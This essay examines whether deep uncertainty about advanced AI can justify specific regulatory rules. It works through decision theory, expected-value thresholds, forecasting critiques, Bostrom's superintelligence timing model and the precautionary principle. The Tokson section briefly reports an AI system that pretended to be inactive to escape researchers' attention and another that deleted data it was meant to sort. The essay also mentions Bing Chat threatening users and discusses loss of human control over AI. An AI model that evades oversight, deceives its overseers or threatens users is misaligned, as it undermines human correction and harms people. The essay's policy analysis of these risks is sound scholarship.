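# Can deep uncertainty about AI outcomes justify specific rules?

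## What is deep uncertainty, and when is a rule specific?

In policy analysis, a decision involves deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities of the outcomes, or how to value those outcomes. Analysts have used the term mostly for climate change, water supply and other problems that stretch over decades. Advanced artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. The people who study it disagree widely about where it is heading and have not agreed on any probabilities, but governments still have to decide what developers may do.

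People draw different conclusions from deep uncertainty about AI. Some want particular laws now, some want to wait for evidence, and some ask only that everyone take care. Environmental lawyers have debated a similar problem for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, a family of legal principles under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, or is even a reason to require protection. Decision theorists and policy analysts have developed methods for choosing without agreed probabilities, such as maximin, minimax regret, robust decision making and info-gap analysis. The question is whether any of these principles or methods can select a specific AI policy, or whether they only support general advice to be careful. People use both "uncertainty" and "rule" to mean several different things, so the two words need defining first.

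### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty nobody knows this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

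Driverless taxis are an AI example of risk. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, counts about 271 million miles without a driver through June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse (95% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or roughly three instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own estimate from about 50 million of the driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the company's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The two figures differ partly because they count different crashes, and Atlanta, with under nine million miles, may not be like Phoenix, with 92 million. But these are questions about how to measure a frequency, and more miles will settle most of them. A city deciding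 whether to license more of the cars can multiply a crash rate by a mileage to get a usable estimate of how many crashes to expect.

Knightian uncertainty is the situation in which one can list the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. The next leading AI model's score on a hard test is an example. The score must fall between 0 and 100%, but we lack probabilities for the scores within that range. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain why in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in training falls along a fairly regular curve, but the particular abilities that come with lower error are much harder to foresee and can seem to appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected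 the problems to stay too hard for AI for several years. Then OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25%.

The border between risk and Knightian uncertainty is blurry. Knight admitted that even one-off judgments show some regularity if one groups enough of them. In intermediate cases, a person can defend a range for a probability (say, between 5% and 30%) but no single figure within it.

Deep uncertainty takes in more than missing probabilities. The definition comes from RAND, an American policy research institute, where Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, applied the term to decisions in which the experts have no answer, or the people deciding have rival answers, to these questions:

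1. Which models describe what will drive the future?
2. Which probabilities fit the key variables in those models?
3. How should one value the possible outcomes?

RAND's current introduction to the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps all three and joins them with "and/or", so a problem with any one of them is enough for deep uncertainty. Knightian uncertainty is then the special case in which only the probabilities are missing. Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. If one expert is sure that the chance of disaster is 1% and another is sure that it is 60%, a minister advised by both is in deep uncertainty, even though neither expert feels uncertain.

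Experts do not share a model of what happens once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI systems. As Kolt and colleagues describe the debate, some people see AI as a highly consequential software product, while others see a transformation of society that brings unprecedented risks. People who see a product think about defects, liability and recalls, and their list of possible outcomes may not include the one that worries the other group, losing control of systems that nobody can recall. Asking the two groups to compare probabilities therefore resolves little of their disagreement. They may also value outcomes differently, and no measurement will determine how much faster medical progress would have to be to justify a small chance of permanently losing human control.

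The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, uses the term more narrowly than RAND does. He applies "deep uncertainty" to probabilities that analysts cannot quantify with reasonable confidence, which is close to Knight's idea, and gives runaway AI as one example. The difference matters in practice because a method that handles missing probabilities well may still require everyone to agree on what each policy would lead to. The methods should be judged against RAND's broader definition, since people disagree about what AI policies would lead to.

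### When advice becomes a rule

An instruction can be as general as "develop AI carefully" or as specific as "do not deploy a model that fails test T until safeguard S is shown to work".

Suppose two companies have each built the same new model. One keeps it in the laboratory for a year, while the other releases it next week and hires a team to watch for misuse. Both can say that they are developing AI carefully, and no inspector could prove otherwise. The instruction to develop AI carefully is general caution, meaning advice to be careful that does not rank one concrete policy above another. A specific rule says who must do what and when, so that an outsider can check compliance. The instruction about test T is a specific rule because it covers whoever would deploy the model, forbids a particular act, and sets how long the ban lasts. An inspector can check compliance with it using only the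 test record and the release date.

The rule is only as specific as what fills its blanks, though. T needs a procedure and a pass mark. "Shown to work" doesn't specify who has to be convinced, or by what evidence. If the company both chooses T and judges S itself, the sentence still looks like a rule, but the company regains most of its freedom.

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), they differ in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it decides whether somebody's conduct was reasonable. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards cost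 more to apply, both for courts and for people trying to predict what a court will decide. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), separates timing from how much detail a law contains. A rule can be crude, and a standard can become very detailed once courts have decided enough cases under it.

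*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws nearly the same contrast for AI, using "principles" instead of "standards". Its example of a principle is that the most capable AI systems should be safe and secure, and its example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate such a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum and lists the drawbacks of each. Inspectors can check compliance with rules more easily, and companies know what is expected of them, but rules go out of date, and companies may comply only superficially or look for loopholes.

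Schuett and colleagues argue that it is hard to write a rule without knowing what adequate behaviour would be. Regulators can still write a principle and let companies, which probably know more, work out how to meet it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore start mostly with principles, under close supervision, and move towards rules as knowledge improves. Kolt and colleagues also see notable advantages in open-ended standards for AI, because rules that try to foresee every contingency will miss some. On this view, deep uncertainty is an argument against specific rules.

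Kaplow's point about timing, however, favors specific rules. A standard gets its content after the act, which is fine for speeding, where courts see thousands of cases and each mistake does limited harm. But if one bad release could do irreversible harm, a court's later finding that the release was unreasonable would do little good. A regulator could avoid this problem by judging every release in advance, but it would then in effect be writing a specific rule for each model.

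A standard is more than general caution when an agency can enforce it. An agency that can fine companies or block releases under a "safe and secure" standard will end up forbidding particular things, though late and case by case. "Develop AI carefully" never leads to such prohibitions because nobody is in charge of interpreting it.

### A running example

Applying all the methods to the same small decision makes them easier to compare. The decision below has three policies and three states. A state is one complete way the world might turn out to be, whatever policy the government chooses. The numbers are invented and measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100.

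| Policy | Benign | Dangerous but controllable | Dangerous and uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Triggered safeguards | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under "no new rule", developers carry on under existing law. If advanced AI is benign, this gives the best result in the table, and if it is dangerous, the result is terrible or nearly so. Under "triggered safeguards", work continues, but a developer must stop deploying a model if tests find a named danger, and may resume only when safeguards work. Compared with "no new rule", the result is slightly worse in the benign state, because of testing and false alarms, but much better when the danger is real and safeguards can contain it. Triggered safeguards hardly help in the uncontrollable state, where no safeguard works and models can cause harm before deployment, while they are running in the laboratory.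 "Halt" stops work on more capable models. It gives up most of the benefits and, by assumption, yields 40 in every state.

All three policies are concrete, in the sense that a government could adopt any one of them and an outsider could tell which it had adopted. Two of them, the safeguards and the halt, are specific rules, provided that someone specifies the tests and the work that has to stop.

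Decision theorists call this kind of table a state-consequence matrix. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) points out that a person has to do a lot of work before the table exists, listing the policies worth considering, dividing the possible futures into states, and deciding what follows from each policy in each state. The states should not depend on the policy. "Catastrophe" therefore cannot be one of the columns, since a halt or a free-for-all would change how likely it is. For the same reason, "uncontrollable" has to mean that no safeguard would work in time under any of the three policies.

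Using only a few states also has a drawback, because each one can cover very different outcomes. Helgeson gives the example of a study of whether Boston should expand its reservoirs as the climate changes. The analysts split all future climates into two groups, those in which the existing reservoirs would meet the city's demand with 95% reliability and those in which they would not. This left forecasters with much less to forecast. But the second group, "too dry", covered everything from a slight shortfall to a severe drought, and no single reliability figure could describe it. The column for uncontrollable AI likewise combines many kinds of disaster, so its 0, 5 and 40 each stand in for a range of values.

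The table also shows Knightian uncertainty rather than deep uncertainty, because each cell holds one number. The model and the values are settled, and only the probabilities are missing. Under deep uncertainty, people would dispute the nine numbers too. Someone who thinks companies would cheat on the tests will want a lower figure than 80 for triggered safeguards. Someone who thinks a halt in one country would only move the work to another will not accept 40.

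### Three questions for every method

Does the method rank concrete policies? Which inputs did it need to do so? And does the ranking survive reasonable changes to those inputs?

Some decision methods do not rank policies, at least not by themselves. Helgeson remarks that the applied methods for deep uncertainty often lack any discernible rule for comparing options and identifying the best, since much of the work goes into setting up the decision well. RAND presents its own family of methods as a way to help people find compromises together rather than to tell them what to do. That can be valuable, but it leaves open who or what makes the choice.

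The question about inputs is there because a method that claims to do without probabilities may need something just as hard to get, such as exact welfare figures or a complete list of states. "Reasonable" changes have no sharp definition, but a fair working test is whether an informed participant in the dispute could defend the new figure. Raising the 5 for triggered safeguards in the uncontrollable state to 15 would pass, but raising it to 95 would contradict the description of the state.

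In decision theory, one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and a sensible chooser drops the dominated policy. Dominance requires no probabilities or exact welfare figures, only the order of the scores within each column. It eliminates nothing from the table, because each policy scores highest in one state: no new rule at 100, triggered safeguards at 80 and the halt at 40. If a critic who expects work to move abroad lowers the halt's score in the uncontrollable state from 40 to 3, triggered safeguards beat the halt in every column (90 to 40, 80 to 40 and 5 to 3), and dominance eliminates the halt. It still cannot choose between triggered safeguards and no new rule, which scores 100 against 90 if AI is benign. The halt's elimination also depends on a single score that the critic and supporters of a halt would dispute.

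## Why not put probabilities on AI outcomes?

When no policy in a table dominates the others, the standard method among economists and decision theorists is to choose the one with the highest expected value. They estimate a probability for each state, multiply each score by the probability of its state, and add up each row to get that policy's expected value. If nobody has measured the probabilities, they use their best guesses.

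In the running example, suppose everyone agrees on a 0.3 chance that advanced AI is dangerous but controllable. They disagree about the chance, q, that it is dangerous and uncontrollable. The benign state has probability 0.7 − q, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.7. Triggered safeguards then have an expected welfare of 90 × (0.7 − q) + 80 × 0.3 + 5q = 87 − 85q. Expected welfare is 73 − 100q with no new rule, and 40 with a halt, whatever q is.

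| q | No new rule | Triggered safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 87 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 78.5 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 61.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 44.5 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 36 | 40 |

Triggered safeguards do better than no new rule at every value of the probability q, and a halt does better than triggered safeguards only when q is above about 0.55. An optimist who puts q at 0.02 and a pessimist who puts it at 0.5 should therefore choose the same policy. People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a specific rule if all their estimates fall on the same side of the point where the best policy changes.

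But this result depends heavily on the agreed 0.3 probability of a danger that safeguards can fix. If that probability is c and the probability of losing control is q, triggered safeguards beat no new rule only if 80c + 15q is more than 10. Someone who puts c at 0.05 and q at 0.02 gets 4.3 and should prefer no new rule. If q is close to zero, the break-even value of c is 0.125. So the case for safeguards over no new rule depends mostly on whether there is at least a one-in-eight chance of a danger they can fix, and much less on the chance of losing control, which gets more of the attention.

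The welfare scores matter too. Someone who thinks the uncontrollable state means human extinction could object that 5 is far too high a score for triggered safeguards. If the score is −1,000, a halt becomes the better choice once q passes about 0.04. If it is −10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.005. The choice then depends on telling one small probability from another, so it matters a great deal where the estimates come from.

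### Are the estimates good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents by similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to use in this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and have a physical theory for extrapolating from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgements, which differ enormously.

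Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with training and a strong record in forecasting) put it at 0.38%. If each group used its figure as q in the running example, both would choose triggered safeguards under the original scores. If safeguards instead scored −10,000 in the uncontrollable state, the experts would choose a halt and the superforecasters would not.

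The comparison is rough because a forecast of extinction includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent it. The table needs the probability of a state that does not depend on which policy the government chooses. Few published estimates of AI risk are of that kind.

A forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't show whether an event they give a 1% chance really has a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports those probabilities exactly, while the other never reports anything below 1% and so greatly overstates rare risks. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

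Narayanan and Kapoor add an argument about legitimacy. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people can reject is a poor justification. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

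The calculation above follows the first part of that advice in how it treats q. The requirement that a policy help even if the risk is negligible is much stricter. If AI is certain to be benign, triggered safeguards score 90 against 100 for no new rule, so they fail this requirement, although they win whenever c is above 0.125. Fire insurance would fail it too, since it wastes money if the house is certain not to burn down. The claim that restrictions would increase the danger is also a forecast about unprecedented events, so it needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing in other people's forecasts.

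In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) disputes the claim that precedents are missing. He splits extinction into three steps: people build AI that generally outperforms humans, the AI turns out not to share human goals, and it wipes out the humans it has displaced. Each step has partial precedents. Machines already surpass people in chess and Go. One AI system deleted the data it was supposed to sort quickly, and another pretended to be inactive to escape its researchers' attention. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three.

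This is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it does less to narrow the range of estimates, because errors multiply too. Suppose that informed people could defend anything from 0.5 to 0.9 for the first step, from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second if the first has happened, and from 0.05 to 0.5 for the third if the first two have. The product then runs from 0.0025 to 0.225, a ninetyfold range. With the original scores, every value in that range leads to the same choice, because all are below 0.55. If uncontrollable AI scores −1,000, the threshold falls to 0.04, and the range includes values on both sides of it. Tokson's case for regulation rests on both the estimates and an argument for choosing the policy with the best worst case.

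### Waiting for better evidence

Governments that wait for better estimates may wait too long, because AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts write with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma". The report warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

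Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the choice. In the running example, the government should still choose triggered safeguards even if a study moved q from 0.1 to 0.3, which would be a major discovery. Evidence about c could matter more, since someone with a low c has reason to prefer no new rule.

Arguments about evidence helped defeat SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable AI models. Several members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from such models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

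Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands like this can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and technology companies fund much of the research. Some failures also give no statistical warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

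Casper and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the climate sceptic Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. These examples show that industries can exploit a high standard of evidence, but not how often such a standard is a mistake, because all the hazards turned out to be real. To judge that, one would also need to look at false alarms.

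Casper and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI risk is a reason to pass process rules now, since these can produce the missing evidence. This argument for specific rules needs no estimate of q. It supports duties to test and report, which are part of triggered safeguards, but gives little support to a halt.

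### Underwriting imagined disasters

Other researchers have tried to make the estimates better. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. It sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that "God alone knows". The aim is to move events out of the last class by imagining them in detail.

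Carpenter and colleagues would model the estimation of AI risks on an exercise from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, and asked what losses they would expect. The AI version would be repeated many times. A team would write a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would then estimate the scenario's likelihood and the losses it would cause. An agency would add these figures to the record of real events, publish a revised estimate of the total risk, and commission the next scenario.

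The mathematics comes from insurance too. If a type of disaster happens on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. Suppose an analyst who relies on experience, without deliberately speculating, notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, the analyst leaves out (1 − π) × λ × ξ of the expected loss. For a disaster that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and an analyst with π = 0.25 misses $1.5 billion of it. Carpenter and colleagues show that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and less if ordinary analysts get better at noticing new risks on their own.

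The model's result is limited because it measures the ordinary analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors by the underwriters but assume that these average out to zero, which makes the estimates less precise but not too high or too low on average. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that errors in guesses about AI catastrophe average out this way. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate a lot may become overconfident and overlook disasters that nobody has imagined yet.

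The scenarios could help with policy even if the probability estimates are poor. Carpenter and colleagues favour stories that include the points at which a different action would have prevented the loss. If the same action would prevent the loss in many stories, say a check on who can order a dangerous chemical, a regulator has found a candidate for a specific rule. Spelling out every step could also calm exaggerated fears, since a vague worry may then seem less probable.

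### The best time to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a different approach and calculates the best policy for many probabilities at once. He asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He counts only their interests and leaves out future generations.

The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

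A fuller version lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait, and while some of them die. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today and r the rate at which research reduces it. The best waiting time in years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

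If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best wait of zero, because waiting a year cuts the risk by only half a percentage point while about 2.5% of people die. If research removes 10% a year, the best wait is about 9.4 years. It falls to 3.9 years at 50% a year and 1.7 years at 90%, because research removes most of the risk sooner. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

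Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future or being averse to risk makes the best launch date later. A better quality of life after the launch makes it earlier. If safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. If tests can reveal how risky the system is, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is better than fixing a date in advance.

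These results hold up fairly well across different probabilities but depend heavily on what one values. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is alarmed that some of Bostrom's settings favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of doom, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, which is more than 40. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, that most people would refuse such a gamble, and that nobody should take it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

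Counting the missing generations could greatly lower the highest acceptable risk. Suppose each person values the survival of humanity as much as V extra years of their own life, and that humanity survives for certain if nobody launches. The highest acceptable risk is then 1,360 / (1,400 + V), which is 97% with V at zero, 49% with V at 1,400, and 10% with V at 12,200. The result also depends on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% even with V at zero. Better forecasts would not remove disagreement over how to value the outcomes, which is the part of deep uncertainty that remains here.

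Bostrom does not offer the model as a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries. He also says that a law allowing deployment only when a system has met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that lawmakers could find it hard to write sensible standards precisely enough. Specifying test T and safeguard S in the running example poses the same difficulty.

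### Catastrophe in American cost-benefit analysis

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993. They follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a working paper, proposed that the circular tell agencies how to handle catastrophic risks. It noted that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating hostile or misaligned AI, and recommended that agencies put numbers on such risks and also explain their reasoning in words.

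Phillips-Robins argues that deep uncertainty, in the narrow sense of having no probabilities for outcomes, is incoherent for practical policymaking. People who say the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway is unknowable still take the subway, so they act as if the chance were tiny. Policymakers can't decline to decide, because doing nothing is also a decision, and every decision is an implicit bet on how likely different outcomes are. Since they can't avoid relying on some probability, it is better to state it openly and improve it.

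But a bet reveals very little about the probability behind it. In the running example, if c is 0.3, a minister who chooses triggered safeguards has acted as if q were below about 0.55. The minister's q could be 0.01 or 0.5. The implied probability is also inferred only after the choice, so it can't have guided the choice. Phillips-Robins is right that people who refuse to estimate still have to decide. That doesn't mean a single number is always available, or that people who disagree about how AI works and what to value will agree once they write their numbers down.

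Phillips-Robins also sees limits to the numbers. Some quantities, such as the size of pandemics, have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve implies. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions a fat tail makes the expected cost of climate change infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. A tiny probability of an enormous loss can also dominate a calculation. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and if human survival were valued highly enough, that chance would have justified banning all such machines. The scores of −1,000 and −10,000 have a similar effect in the running example. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to distrust any result that rests on very small probabilities of huge losses unless they can also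 make a plausible case for the policy in words.

OMB (2023) issued a revised Circular A-4 in November 2023, replacing the version from September 2003. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in early 2025, and OMB brought back the 2003 text. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates the withdrawal to January, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) dates it to February. Agencies may now have less reason to calculate costs and benefits at all. In December, Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, described formal instructions to agencies to ignore benefit-cost analysis in certain circumstances, and concluded that if the practice survives, it will have to be outside the executive branch.

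## Does the precautionary principle tell a regulator what to do?

Cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities and prices that nobody can defend for advanced AI. Environmental regulators had the same trouble with chemicals, fisheries and the climate, and many of them turned to the precautionary principle, which lets them act before anyone has proved harm. Whether it also helps them decide how to act depends on the wording. The economist Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*.

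### From the North Sea to Brussels

The precautionary principle entered law in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, when the government was tackling acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. In 1987 ministers from the countries around that sea agreed that they might need to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. The UN General Assembly had already gone further in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects.

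The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". It doesn't rule out other reasons for delay, so a government that postponed a measure because it cost too much would still comply. The UN climate convention of the same year has a similar clause, and the Maastricht Treaty made precaution a basis of European environmental policy.

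In 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and did not mention cost. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Four years later the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that the principle requires a ban until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

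The legal scholar Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, distinguished four versions, which run from mild to strict:

1. Uncertainty does not preclude regulation of an activity that might do significant harm.
2. Regulators should add a margin of safety, by setting limits below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
3. Operators must use the best available technology to reduce the risk, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.
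4. Regulators should prohibit the activity, unless its operators show that there is no appreciable risk.

In the running example, the mildest version permits all three policies. The margin-of-safety version is hard to apply because nobody has measured a level of AI capability at which harm begins. A duty to use the best available technology roughly resembles triggered safeguards, and prohibition resembles a halt that developers can end by proving safety. So a government that adopts "the precautionary principle" still has to choose a version, which is nearly the same as choosing a policy. Stewart rejects the strict versions. He thinks uncertainty as such does not justify precaution, though regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information first.

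In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission tried to make the principle usable. It said regulators should start with a scientific evaluation, and should invoke the principle only if the evaluation identifies a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with those taken in similar cases. Regulators should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measures as evidence comes in, and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission left politicians to choose the acceptable level of risk.

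This is a sensible checklist for a measure that somebody has already proposed, but it doesn't tell a regulator what to propose. Vlek's *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* reports that in 2006 a committee of the British House of Commons called the principle "ill-defined and practically unsatisfactory" and advised the government not to use the term. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) is less critical, finding that the principle does address harms that nobody can quantify but works more as sound advice than as a method of analysis.

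### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the Rio Declaration's version of the principle. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn, and he thinks regulators may also act without proof of harm. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and the longer *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he criticizes a strong version, under which regulators must act whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

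He argues that regulation creates plausible risks too. Strict rules can take away benefits, as when long drug trials delay a medicine that would have saved lives. They can also push people towards something worse, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. They also cost money, and poorer people die younger. Researchers have estimated that regulatory spending causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent, depending on the study. If a risk only has to be plausible to count, all of these risks count. The strong version then requires regulators to prevent both the harm from the activity and the harm from regulating it, which they cannot do.

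Sunstein's best example is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year. The stricter limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But the expense itself could have led to nearly 30 deaths a year if one person dies for every $7 million spent on regulation, or four if the figure is $50 million. Higher water bills might also have led some households to switch to private wells, which can contain a lot of arsenic. A regulator who has to avoid every plausible threat to health cannot choose either limit.

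The strong version also forbids all three policies in the running example. With no new rule, people might lose control of AI. A halt might delay cures for people who are ill now, and triggered safeguards carry some of both risks.

Sunstein argues that many people find the strong version helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People feel losses more sharply than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to think of nature as safe and technology as risky. They may also picture a disaster without considering how likely it is. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, some people probably put themselves in more danger by driving further to avoid being shot. In the AI debate, someone who pictures a rogue system will think a halt is the cautious choice, someone who pictures a dying patient whom AI might help will think speed is, and both can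 cite the strong version.

Much of this objection depends on how little harm it takes to trigger the principle. A version that applied only to irreversible disasters would not treat a higher water bill and the loss of human control as the same kind of threat. Sunstein accepts that some people could defend strict climate policy because the risks of warming are far greater than the risks of cutting emissions, but he points out that they would then be choosing the policy by comparing risks. He later endorsed a separate principle for catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown. Farber reports that defenders of precaution also reply that human biases run in the other direction too, and that the principle corrects for how people misjudge probabilities.

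### Peterson's incoherence argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal charge in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He argued that even a weak version conflicts with other things we want from a decision rule. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument in order to attack it. Peterson's decision-maker has no numerical probabilities, only judgements such as "extremely likely". Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson then states four conditions:

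- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other act, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Dominance.** Do not prefer an act to another that does at least as well in every state.
- **Total order.** Be able to rank any two acts, without going round in circles.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.

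Peterson proved that no ranking of acts can meet all four conditions. The conflict is easiest to see between the precaution condition and the Archimedean one. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points from +10 to +5 lowers the expected gain by half a point, and moving ten from −10 to −5 raises it by half a point. Together, the two changes produce a gamble exactly as good as the original. But if only −10 counts as fatal, the chance of a fatal outcome has dropped from 25% to 15%. If that drop is big enough, the precaution condition makes the new gamble strictly better, which contradicts the two being equally good. Peterson concluded that the principle can guide what regulators believe or how they decide, but cannot select an action.

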